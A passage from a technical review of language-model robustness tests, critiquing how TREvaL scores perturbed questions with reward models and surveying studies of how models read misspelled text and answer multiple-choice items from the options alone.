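Misspelling, a letter-level change, accounts for about three quarters of the total loss. The two true word-level changes lowered scores by about 5% or less on average, even at the highest intensity. This effect is modest given the workshop abstract's conclusion that language models "frequently exhibit vulnerability to word-level perturbations". Wang and colleagues left that sentence out of the abstract of the 2025 journal version, which mentions only a general lack of robustness.

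The comparison between misspelling and the other edits is also uneven, because "33%" appears to refer to characters for misspellings and to words for the other two edits. At the highest setting, misspelling added 14 letters to the original 43 characters of the question about Veronica, producing "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english?", while synonym replacement changed only one word.

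The lowest misspelling setting and the highest swapping setting each affected four words in this question. Their average drop rates across all questions were 7.0% and 5.2%, much closer than 24.4% and 5.2%. Much of the apparent difference between misspelling and swapping may therefore come from the number of damaged words, although this word count comes from only one of the 1,000 questions.

### The reward model sees the altered question

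Wang and colleagues had the reward model score each answer against the version of the question that had produced it, clean or altered. The following scores are for Beaver-7B's answers about Veronica.

| Question | Answer in brief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| what is the meaning of veronica in english? | a female name of Latin origin, "true image"; a short form of two longer names; also a surname | 42.3 |
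| what is the meaning that veronica in english? | a female name of Latin origin, "true image"; also a surname | 31.9 |
| what is the meaning : veronica in english? | "true image", but also a variant of the name Virginia | 42.4 |
| what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh? | a small village in Serbia | 30.6 |

The second answer has the same meaning as the first, minus a minor detail, but its score is 24.59% lower. This may be because the second answer is shorter or because the question is ungrammatical. The third answer wrongly links Veronica to Virginia, yet it scores slightly higher than the original.

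The answer about a village in Serbia is unrelated to the original question, but it scores only 1.3 points below the correct second answer. It does, however, fit a question about "vejonica". Scoring against the altered question can therefore hide a misunderstanding as well as penalise an answer that is still right.

The solution is to grade both answers against the clean question. If *x* is the clean question with the answer *y*, *x′* is the altered question with the answer *y′*, and *r* is the score, the total loss has two parts:

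$$r(x,y) - r(x',y') = \underbrace{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}_{\text{change in the answer}} + \underbrace{r(x,y') - r(x',y')}_{\text{effect of the altered question on the score}}$$

Only the first part measures damage to the answer. The second answer in the table lost 10.4 points. If the reward model gave it 40 points when paired with the clean question (an invented figure), 2.3 of the lost points would come from the change in the answer and 8.1 from the change in the question's wording. This check requires one more score for each answer, but no new answers from the models.

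### Length and format also affect the score

For another question, Beaver-7B had to list "five tools of security management to overcome computer crime". After "tools" and "management" were swapped, it still listed five sensible measures, including firewalls and encryption. But it gave each one a short sentence instead of a longer explanation, and the score fell from 91.7 to 40.8. When swaps scrambled most of the question, the answer scored 68.7, higher than after the single swap, probably because the reward model gave detailed answers higher scores.

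The prompt format had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues normally put each question into a template that marks the start of a conversation and labels the speakers. They removed it for the Llama 2 models, which sometimes took on the wrong role. In one example, Llama2-chat-7B explained the phrase "cross over the rainbow bridge" in almost the same way with and without the template, but it scored 73 without the template and 52.3 with it. The second score is 28% lower, a larger drop than the average loss from the heaviest misspellings. The first three models kept the template, so comparisons between them and the Llama 2 models are unreliable.

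When the question about the rainbow bridge was misspelled beyond recognition, Llama2-chat-7B apologised, asked the user to clarify, and then invented the user's reply. The reward model scored this response 15.8. Asking for clarification is a sensible reply to an unreadable message, so it would be fairer to count such requests separately.

Researchers can test for an effect of length by comparing only answers of similar length. In a related experiment, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) checked a result this way, using only pairs of answers that differed by at most three tokens. A second set of answers to the clean questions would show how much the scores vary without any edit.

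### Replacements that change the question

The synonyms in *TREvaL* often aren't synonyms. In the question about Veronica, "of" became "that" at one intensity and a colon at another. This is probably because the synonym replacement is based on BERT-Attack, according to the notes to the published code. BERT-Attack generates candidates that fit the context but often change the meaning.

Some replacements changed the correct answer. One prompt describes "a great islamic scholar and mathematician who died in 1131 ce", which fits Omar Khayyam. An altered version gives the year of death as 115, so a lower score on this version does not indicate a weakness in the model.

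The same prompt also shows that choosing questions by answer length doesn't exclude those with only one right answer. When "scholar" became "historian", Beaver-7B wrote a long reply in the voice of the dead man without naming him, and the score fell by only 6%. When another replacement garbled the first two words, the model answered "Al-Battani", another mathematician, and the score fell by 59%. Neither answer identifies Khayyam, so a grader with a list of correct answers would have marked both wrong.

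As with *PromptRobust*, human ratings and separate scores for the accepted questions would fix this part of the test. An ordinary accuracy test could cover the questions with one right answer. The remaining questions would still need a reward model, but it would no longer have to score facts that can be checked against a list of correct answers.

The faulty replacements probably make models look more sensitive to synonyms than they are, so the true effect may be below 3.7%. But the low intensity biases the result the other way, because the test replaced very few words in short questions.

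### Percentages without a natural zero

Beaver-7B's average score fell from 43.2 on clean questions to 28.4 with the heaviest misspellings, a drop rate of 34%. Adding 40 points to every score would change the averages to 83.2 and 68.4 and the drop rate to 18% for the same answers. A reward of zero does not mean that an answer has no value, so a percentage drop in reward lacks the clear meaning of a percentage drop in accuracy, where zero means no correct answers.

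The reason lies in the way reward models learn. Many of them train on pairs of answers to the same question, one of which people preferred. Wu and colleagues give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer to the question *x*, and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the other answer. The function σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. Adding 40 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, so training does not determine where zero falls on the score scale.

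The same is true if the added number varies from question to question. Raising every score for one question by 10 and lowering every score for another by 5 would not affect the objective, because it only compares answers to the same question. TREvaL, however, compares scores across questions when it subtracts the score for an altered question from the score for a clean one. A reward model may still treat similar questions alike in practice, but this objective does not require it to. Grading both answers against the clean question also avoids this problem.

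Wang and colleagues note that their reward model learned from rankings, so its absolute scores don't measure robustness. They conclude that the drop rate should be trusted instead, but calculating it involves dividing by the clean score, so it still depends on the absolute values.

A win rate would not require a zero point. The reward model would score both answers as replies to the clean question, and researchers would report how often the answer to the clean version scored higher than the answer to the edited version. If an edit did no harm, each answer would win about half of the time. The raw scores can also show how large the differences are, but only if nobody has rescaled them. Under the objective above, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance.

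Researchers who want a percentage could instead use the score of an irrelevant answer as the zero. Two of Beaver-7B's answers suggest roughly where that zero might lie. The model answered one misspelled version of the question about Veronica by asking what "a picture is worth a thousand words" means, and scored 13.9. It answered a misspelled question about computer crime by saying that a game of croquet uses nine hoops, and scored 26.7. Pairing each question with answers to other questions would give a better estimate and take little work.

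### Does fine-tuning make models less robust?

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that robustness tended to decrease with fine-tuning, a claim that also appears in the abstract of the 2025 version. The 2023 results only partly support this claim.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Clean score | Score with heaviest misspellings | Average drop rate, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 22.6 | 15.7 | 7.8% |
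| Alpaca-7B | supervised | 37.2 | 27.7 | 7.8% |
| Beaver-7B | supervised and RLHF | 43.2 | 28.4 | 11.0% |
| Llama2-7B | none | 50.2 | 44.6 | 4.9% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | supervised and RLHF | 60.8 | 48.2 | 5.4% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | supervised and RLHF | 62.5 | 45.5 | 6.3% |
| Llama2-chat-70B | supervised and RLHF | 63.6 | 49.9 | 5.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning did not change the average drop rate in the first family, but RLHF raised it by about three percentage points. The drop rate rose by only half a point between the two Llama 2 models of the same size, and the paper gives no margin of error. Model size had no consistent effect.

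One part of the evidence for the claim is stronger when losses are measured in points rather than as drop rates. With the heaviest misspellings, Llama2-7B lost 5.6 points and Llama2-chat-7B lost 12.6. In the first family, the loss rose with each stage of fine-tuning, from 6.9 to 9.5 to 14.8 points. These differences don't depend on where the scale starts.

However, Llama-7B's score had little room to fall. Its average on clean questions, 22.6, lies between the scores of the two irrelevant answers. If 13.9 is treated as zero, the heaviest misspellings removed 79% of Llama-7B's score, 41% of Alpaca-7B's and 51% of Beaver-7B's. On the original scale, the figures are 31%, 26% and 34%. Changing the zero point therefore moves Llama-7B from second-most robust of the three to least robust, with the same answers. The two smaller Llama 2 models keep the same order on both scales, so they are better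 evidence that fine-tuning reduces robustness somewhat, but they are only one pair.

Two other features of the design put Beaver-7B at a disadvantage. The reward model comes from the same project, and Beaver-7B was probably trained to score highly on this or a similar reward model. That would raise its score on clean questions more than on garbled ones, which are less likely to have appeared in its training. Wang and colleagues also selected questions for which Beaver-7B had given long answers. If some of those answers were long by chance, new ones would tend to be shorter and score lower even if the questions were unchanged. Choosing the questions with a different model and scoring the answers with an unrelated reward model would remove both problems.

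The fine-tuned models were less robust, but their answers weren't worse. Beaver-7B scored higher on the most heavily misspelled questions than Llama-7B did on clean ones, and Llama2-chat-7B outscored Llama2-7B on every kind of edit at every intensity. By this measure, a user who makes many mistakes would still be better off with the fine-tuned model, though the advantage would be smaller than for a careful typist.

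The results for harm differ from those for helpfulness. On average, the edits raised the cost score by 6.2% for Llama2-7B but only 0.3% for Llama2-chat-7B, so fine-tuning seems to have made harmlessness more stable in this family. In the first family, the cost score fell slightly for Llama-7B and rose by about 7.5% for the other two. It is doubtful whether these figures measure harm at all, because the remark about croquet hoops, which seems harmless, raised the cost score from 19.8 to 45.3. Wang and colleagues also say that their edits aren't well suited to testing harmlessness.

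The paper also offers an argument based on the models' parameters. It plots how performance responded when the parameters of Llama-7B, Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B were changed by similar amounts. A flat plot would mean that small changes to a model do little damage. According to the text, Llama-7B had the least flat plot and Beaver-7B the flattest, which would suggest that fine-tuning made the models more stable, not less. The paper nevertheless presents the plots as support for its claim, so it may use "flatness" to mean the opposite. In either case, changing a model's parameters is different from changing a word in a question.

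Research on image models suggests that fine-tuning may make a language model somewhat less robust. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that resistance to changes found by search at first rose with accuracy, then declined as training continued. If language models behave the same way, the effect of fine-tuning depends on when it stops. Comparing one finished model with its predecessor would not show this, but testing copies saved at several points during fine-tuning would show whether robustness peaks and then falls.

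### Reward models are sensitive to wording too

A reward model is itself a language model, or built from one, so altered wording can affect it too. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher. Wu and colleagues altered the items in 28 ways, including misspelling words, paraphrasing and deleting one word. They applied most of these changes equally to both answers, so a fair penalty for bad spelling would lower both scores without changing which was higher.

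Accuracy still fell substantially, and for some alterations it was below the 50% expected from guessing. In the maths items, every correct answer had its result in a box, while every wrong one had it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of some reward models fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. These models had evidently relied on the format to identify correct answers.

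They also found that some alterations hardly changed which answer a reward model preferred but changed the scores a great deal. This finding matters more for TREvaL, which relies on those scores. Part of the loss it measures may come from instability in the reward model.

Wu and colleagues also trained a more stable reward model. They paraphrased each answer *y* to get a new version *ỹ* and minimised the average of

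$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where *s* is the human score for the answer. The first term penalises departures from that score, and the second penalises different scores for the two versions. The number α sets the weight of the second term, and they used 10 in most experiments. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would make the second term zero but would be useless, so accuracy needs checking as well.

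| Type of item | Ordinary training, original → altered | Added paraphrase term, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder conversation | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The new reward model lost less accuracy on altered items in all four groups. It was less accurate on the original items, but more accurate on the altered ones, except in the safety group. The gains extended to alterations that had not appeared in training.

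This method could make TREvaL less sensitive to harmless differences between answers, such as a reworded definition. It is less clear that it would help with altered questions, because Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the answers in training, after paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in early tests. Using the clean question for both scores is simpler and more direct.

Results may also depend on which reward model grades the answers. Luo and Cao (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for prompts and answers on which two reward models disagreed most and had a trusted judge settle each case. Their ranking of ten reward models differed substantially from the rankings on conventional benchmarks, so a high benchmark score is not enough to justify using a single reward model. Several reward models could grade TREvaL's answers,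 and people could check the cases where the models disagree on whether an edit made the answer worse.

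## Studies of how models read misspelled and scrambled words

When a model gives a wrong answer to a misspelled question, an accuracy count or reward score doesn't show whether it misread the question or read it correctly and then made a mistake. Word-level changes rarely cause misreading because a word like "biggest" reaches the model as a familiar token, but "plnaet" is split into fragments from which the model has to recover "planet". Letter-level tests therefore measure this recovery together with whatever the question was meant to test.

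### Broken tokens, noise and missing letters

A misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens and also removes or misplaces some of its letters. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these two effects through experiments on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with whole-number answers. One condition inserted invisible characters, which surround each letter with noise but leave it in place. The 2026 conference version, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, added misspelled words and words with shuffled letters.

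The table shows results for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B without its "thinking" mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The model could still write out its working.

| Input | State of the letters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, normal tokens | intact | 94.1% |
| Clean text, one token per character | intact | 91.4% |
| One invisible character after every character | intact, with noise in between | 43.4% |
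| Letters shuffled in every word | all present, in the wrong order | 40.7% |
| Four edits in every word | many wrong or missing | 1.1% |

Breaking up the tokens lowered the score by only 2.7 points, so this model can work without the tokens it was trained on. The much larger losses further down the table come mainly from noise, wrong order and missing letters.

However, splitting a word into single characters is an unusually tidy way to break it up. Real misspellings often produce misleading fragments, like the "elf" in "develfopment", and these can do more harm. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two As. The tokenizer had merged many of the single As with neighbouring letters. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, one A did less damage than two. The 2.7 points are therefore probably a low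 estimate of the accuracy lost to broken tokens when words are misspelled.

Accuracy also depended on how many words the researchers altered:

| Share of words altered | Four edits per word | Letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 48.4% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 38.5% |

These figures are sums from a breakdown of the model's responses, so the last one differs slightly from the 40.7% reported elsewhere in the paper.

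The misspellings are far harsher than ordinary typing errors. Four edits can leave almost nothing of a five-letter word. An "a" can become "@", "4" or one of three other letters, and an "e" can become "3", so an edit can add a stray digit to an arithmetic problem. In Kodavali and Singh's experiments, typos in 30% of the words lowered accuracy on MMLU by only 3.9 points, compared with 46 points here. Their typos were milder, and their questions were multiple-choice, so the answer options could help a model guess what a damaged word meant.

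### How models rebuild words

When Zhuo and colleagues split clean text into characters, the models didn't comment on the odd format or write the text out again before solving the problem, so if they repaired the words, they did so internally.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for this internal repair. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers build on. Yang and colleagues gave three models text split into characters. At each layer, they compared the hidden state of every character with the model's vocabulary and noted the five closest entries. Their recovery score for a layer is

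$$R = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

where *T* is the set of tokens that the text would normally contain and *P* is the set of all the entries they noted. If a question normally has five different tokens and four of them turn up among the closest entries, the score is 80%.

| Model | Highest recovery score | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
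| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

The ranges cover four multiple-choice benchmarks. All three models rebuilt at least half of the tokens, although nothing in the input marked which characters belonged together. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the score does not predict accuracy across models. The timing of the recovery may matter more. Llama rebuilt only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later.

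A recovered word could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from the hidden states. If *h* is the hidden state of a character and *w* is the direction that the model associates with the word, they replaced *h* with

$$h - \langle h, w \rangle\, w$$

When *w* has length 1, this subtracts exactly the part of *h* that points towards the word. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction started in the early layers, but hardly at all when it started in late layers. The models therefore seem to need the rebuilt words only until they have used them to interpret the question.

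Yang and colleagues also blocked attention, which lets one token's hidden state take in information from others, between characters of the same word. Blocking it in the early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy, which suggests that the models assemble words by combining neighbouring characters. The experiments used correctly spelled text, so they do not show how a model handles wrong letters.

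Rebuilding a word from its letters is also different from reasoning about the letters. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-9B correctly spelled out 97.4% of 814 words that have their own token, but did poorly when asked whether a word contained a particular letter.

### Spelling or context

A reader can recover a damaged word from its remaining letters or from the rest of the sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied these two sources separately. They scrambled some or all of the letters between the first and last in words of at least ten letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They also replaced none, some or all of the surrounding words with underscores.

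They then measured how closely the hidden state of the scrambled word's last token matched that of the intact word, using cosine similarity:

$$\frac{x_o \cdot x_s}{\lVert x_o \rVert \, \lVert x_s \rVert}$$

Here *x<sub>o</sub>* is the hidden state of the original word and *x<sub>s</sub>* is the hidden state of the scrambled word. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The comparison uses the word's last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole word.

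In three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the match was poor at first and improved through the layers. It ended close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the largest model, the match for badly scrambled words declined again in the later layers, which Wei and colleagues interpret as the model treating them as unrelated words. Removing the context made almost no difference, however badly the word was scrambled. The researchers conclude that the models rely on spelling and, unlike people, do not use context when the spelling is too damaged.

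The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because these models process text from left to right, so words after the scrambled one cannot affect its hidden state. Much of the context therefore could not have changed the score. A model could still use those later words when producing its answer, but cosine similarity at the scrambled word would not measure this.

Long scrambled words are also easier to identify without context. Few English words other than "relationship" fit the letters of "relatinioshp", but "form" and "from" have the same letters and the same first and last letter. In "a letter form my sister", "form" is a correctly spelled word, and only the rest of the sentence shows that "from" was meant. Wei and colleagues excluded short words, so their results do not show how models handle such cases.

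### Rewriting the question first

A model can also repair a text by writing out a clean version before solving the problem. To measure how often this happens, Zhuo and colleagues had Qwen3-30B sort its own responses into three groups. The results below are for text with one invisible character inserted after each original character.

| Response | Share of responses | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewrite | 22.4% | 93% |
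| Faulty rewrite | 44.9% | 28% |
| No rewrite | 32.7% | 33% |

Zhuo and colleagues combine correct and faulty rewrites and report that the model solved 49.6% of the problems it tried to rewrite, compared with 33% of the others. But accuracy was slightly lower with a faulty rewrite than with none, so only correct rewrites were associated with higher accuracy. The model may have produced those for the questions it could read best.

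A further experiment gives better evidence that rewriting helps. With an instruction to remove meaningless characters from the text, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. With one worked example of a rewrite, it rose to 78.8%. (The paper attributes this figure to the thinking mode in its text but to the ordinary mode in its table.) Llama-3.1-70B, which had rewritten only 5% of the problems without being told to, improved from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. Both prompts also revealed that the text was corrupted, which may account for part of each gain.

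Zhuo and colleagues expected the model to rewrite the text by skipping each invisible character and copying the next letter. Instead it wrote whole words as single tokens, even when the example showed a rewrite split into characters. They infer that the model had understood the noisy text before it began to rewrite. This is weak evidence by itself, because models normally write common words as single tokens, however they arrive at them.

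The effect of length is more informative. Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant introduction about an arcade game in front of each problem. On clean text, this lowered accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.2%. With invisible characters throughout, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%, although the problem itself was no more damaged than before. A simple rule for skipping characters would work equally well after a long introduction. The model's ability to filter out noise seems to weaken as noise accumulates, so a letter-level test with long questions may give a worse result than one with short questions at the same intensity. (In the later version of the paper, the clean accuracy with a medium-length introduction appears as 0.035. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.935, the figure in the earlier version.)

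The researchers also found signs of this filtering inside the models. Some attention heads focused mostly on the real characters, and the hidden states for noisy and clean text remained fairly similar in most layers. The researchers caution that these findings don't reveal the full mechanism.

### The effects of size and reasoning

Larger models coped better with broken tokens, as the results on clean text split into characters show:

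| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |

The largest change within the Qwen family comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gap between these two models is under 6 points on normal text but almost 28 on split text. The smaller model can evidently do most of the arithmetic but fails at reading the split text. Size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B lost more than the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

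Reasoning before answering helped most of the time. This table gives accuracy without and with reasoning when Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters.

| Model | One after every character | Three after every character |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.2% → 88.5% | 32.8% → 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.3% → 79.8% | 19.9% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.4% → 57.5% | 2.6% → 2.2% |

Reasoning more than doubled DeepSeek's accuracy on the noisiest text but did not improve Qwen3-30B's, probably because Qwen3-30B could read too little of the text to reason about it. When the letters in every word were shuffled, Qwen3-30B scored lower with reasoning than without, and the paper does not explain why.

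The gains do not seem to come from more frequent rewriting. With one invisible character after each character, Qwen3-30B rewrote about two thirds of the problems in either mode, and about a fifth of all its responses contained a correct rewrite. The extra reasoning may have helped it notice and correct misreadings, for example when a misread quantity led to an impossible answer.

### Letters, words and word order inside small models

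Early research suggested that how a model reads text affects which edits lower its performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) found that language models of the time were generally more sensitive to letter-level than to word-level changes. ELMo, an older model that builds its representation of each word from characters, did as well as XLNet and RoBERTa on some letter-level changes but was more sensitive to changes in word order.

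In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) suggest why changing word order often does little damage. They rearranged characters, parts of words and whole words, and found that models relied mainly on which characters are next to each other. Moving a word across a sentence changes the sentence a great deal but keeps nearly all of these neighbouring pairs. Most of the pairs are lost when the letters inside words are shuffled, even though the words stay in order.

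Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared such changes inside four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models. They altered 300 passages from Wikipedia and measured the models' negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. They also had the models continue each passage and calculated how much the continuation changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). These are the results for the smallest GPT-2, whose negative log-likelihood on clean text was 3.92:

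| Change | Log-likelihood measure at 5% | At 30% | At 50% | Change in continuation at 5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Neighbouring keys | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| WordNet synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

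At 5%, letter-level changes look much worse than word-level ones. But the percentage refers to characters in the first two rows and to words in the next two. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

of containing at least one error. The 5% figure for neighbouring keys is therefore closer to the 30% figures for words. By that comparison, typing errors did somewhat more damage than synonyms (5.91 against 5.43) and much less than random words (7.38). The changes in the continuation give the same order.

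For both kinds of letter-level change, the log-likelihood measure fell between 30% and 50%, as if the text had become easier to read, even though the continuations kept drifting further from the original. Chan and colleagues appear to have calculated the measure on the altered text itself. If so, it probably fell because heavily damaged text consists mostly of single-character tokens, which are easier to guess than whole words since there are only a few dozen characters to choose from. The measure would then partly reflect how predictable the damage is rather than how well the model has read the passage.

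Comparing hidden states presents a similar difficulty. Letter-level changes made GPT-2's hidden states differ most from those for the clean text, while shuffling tokens left them comparatively similar. But a typo can turn one token into three, so a comparison by position then pairs later words with the wrong ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this misalignment may account for part of the difference. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem when they measured the match between scrambled and intact words, because they located the end of the word in both texts.

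Chan and colleagues could run one of their experiments only on replaced and shuffled tokens, because these changes keep the number of tokens constant. They restored the clean output of one attention head at a time and measured how much of the damage this undid. Restoring heads that favour repeating a token they attend to tended to undo the most. It is unknown whether the same heads help with misspelled words, and the researchers do not claim that copying causes the recovery.

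### Misreading and misunderstanding

Zhuo and colleagues gave their automatic grader an example of sensible reasoning based on a misreading. The original problem says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and asks for the total number of bolts, which is 3. The faulty rewrite is about a robot that takes 2 blue balls and half a red one. The response adds these to get 2.5, then gives 2 as the answer on the grounds that it has to be a whole number. The arithmetic fits the misread question, so we can't tell from the wrong answer whether the model could have solved the real one.

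Such misreadings probably account for most of the losses from misspelling. With 30% of words misspelled, Qwen3-30B failed on 51.8% of the problems. It failed after rewriting the problem incorrectly in 29.0% of all cases, and after a rewrite that the grader marked as correct in another 20.2%. The grader marked 67.3% of all responses as correct rewrites, and the model fails on only 5.9% of clean problems, so failures after correct rewrites should have made up about 4% of all cases rather than 20.2%. Unless these problems were unusually hard, the grader must have missed many misreadings. With every word misspelled, it marked 16.2% of the responses as correct rewrites, although the model solved only about 3% of those problems.

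If the excess failures are also misreadings, about 45 of the 52 points come from misreading, and very little of the fall from 94.1% to 48.2% reflects difficulty with arithmetic. It is therefore misleading to rank a model's sensitivity to typos against its sensitivity to synonyms as if both measured understanding. A model that fails when "largest" becomes "biggest" has received an intact, familiar word, whereas one that fails after a heavy misspelling may never have received the question in a usable form.

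To separate errors in reading from errors in answering, researchers can have the model rewrite the misspelled question with correct spelling, check the result against the original, and report accuracy separately for the questions it read correctly. People or a simple text comparison should do the checking, because a grader based on the same model may overlook the same errors. Splitting the clean question into characters would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from broken tokens alone.

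Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model may not need to read the misspelled word. In "Which is the largest pxqzvt in the solar system?", little of "planet" remains, but the rest of the question is enough to produce "Jupiter". To find out which source a model used, researchers could show it the misspelled word alone, the sentence with a blank in its place, and the complete misspelled sentence. If the model answers equally well with the blank, the misspelling hasn't tested whether it can read or understand the word.

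## Tests that reword a question or change what it asks

If a model can answer with one word blanked out, it may also be able to answer with the whole question missing. On a multiple-choice test this can happen whenever the options give the answer away. Take a program that ignores the question and always picks the longest option:

| Question | Options | Program's answer | One-word change | New correct answer |
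|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these planets is the smallest? | Mars, Earth, Venus, Mercury | Mercury (right) | "smallest" → "largest" | Earth |
| Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis? | oxygen, helium, neon, carbon dioxide | carbon dioxide (right) | "absorb" → "release" | oxygen |
| Which of these animals is a mammal? | trout, frog, eagle, hedgehog | hedgehog (right) | "mammal" → "bird" | eagle |
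| Which of these months has the fewest days? | June, April, May, February | February (right) | "fewest" → "most" | May |

The program gets all four right, and it still will if someone misspells the questions, scrambles them or replaces every word with a synonym. Its drop rate is zero and none of its answers flip, so by the usual measures it is more robust than every language model. The changes in the fourth column keep the same options but make a different one correct, and the program scores zero on them. A test of invariance never includes such changes, so it can't distinguish this program from a model that understands the questions.

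### Answering from the options alone

Real models can do some of what the program does. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most frequent answer. The largest gain was 33 points, when Llama-2-70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the tested models may have told them apart by style alone.

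To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers showed them the question with four blank options, or with the right answer in all four places. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do better than guessing. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option on its own than when they saw all four together, which suggests that they compare the options. The researchers also had the models invent a question to fit the options. Of 100 questions that Llama-2-70B invented for ARC, 28 had the same meaning as the original.

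*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models. All scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Step-by-step reasoning raised these scores significantly in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they answered without seeing the question. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly picked the car engine, because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. More often than using crude shortcuts like this, the models recalled facts about the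 options or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, their guesses at the question matched the original 83% of the time when they chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. The researchers conclude that success without the question isn't always a flaw, since rebuilding a question takes knowledge of the subject.

These experiments show how well models can answer with only the options and an instruction to use any strategy. A model that has the question may well use it. The result still matters for perturbation tests, because a model that can't read a damaged question can still use the options. Suppose a model scores 95% on clean questions, 89% on misspelled ones and 56% with no question (the first two figures are invented). The misspellings lower the score by 6 points, a drop rate of 6%. But having the question adds only 39 points to the model's score, and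 the misspellings remove 15% of that gain. Researchers could report the options-only score beside every drop rate with very little extra work.

Tran lists twelve cases from ARC in which editing the question, but not the options, changed the model's answer from right to wrong. The model's answers in these cases must have depended in some way on the question's text, even if it handled the edits badly. The longest-option program would have given the same answer before and after each edit, because it uses only the options.

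Removing the answer options removes the shortcut, which is one argument for open questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from a benchmark about what people in a story believe. Models that reason before answering improved substantially, but Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

### Words in the wrong order

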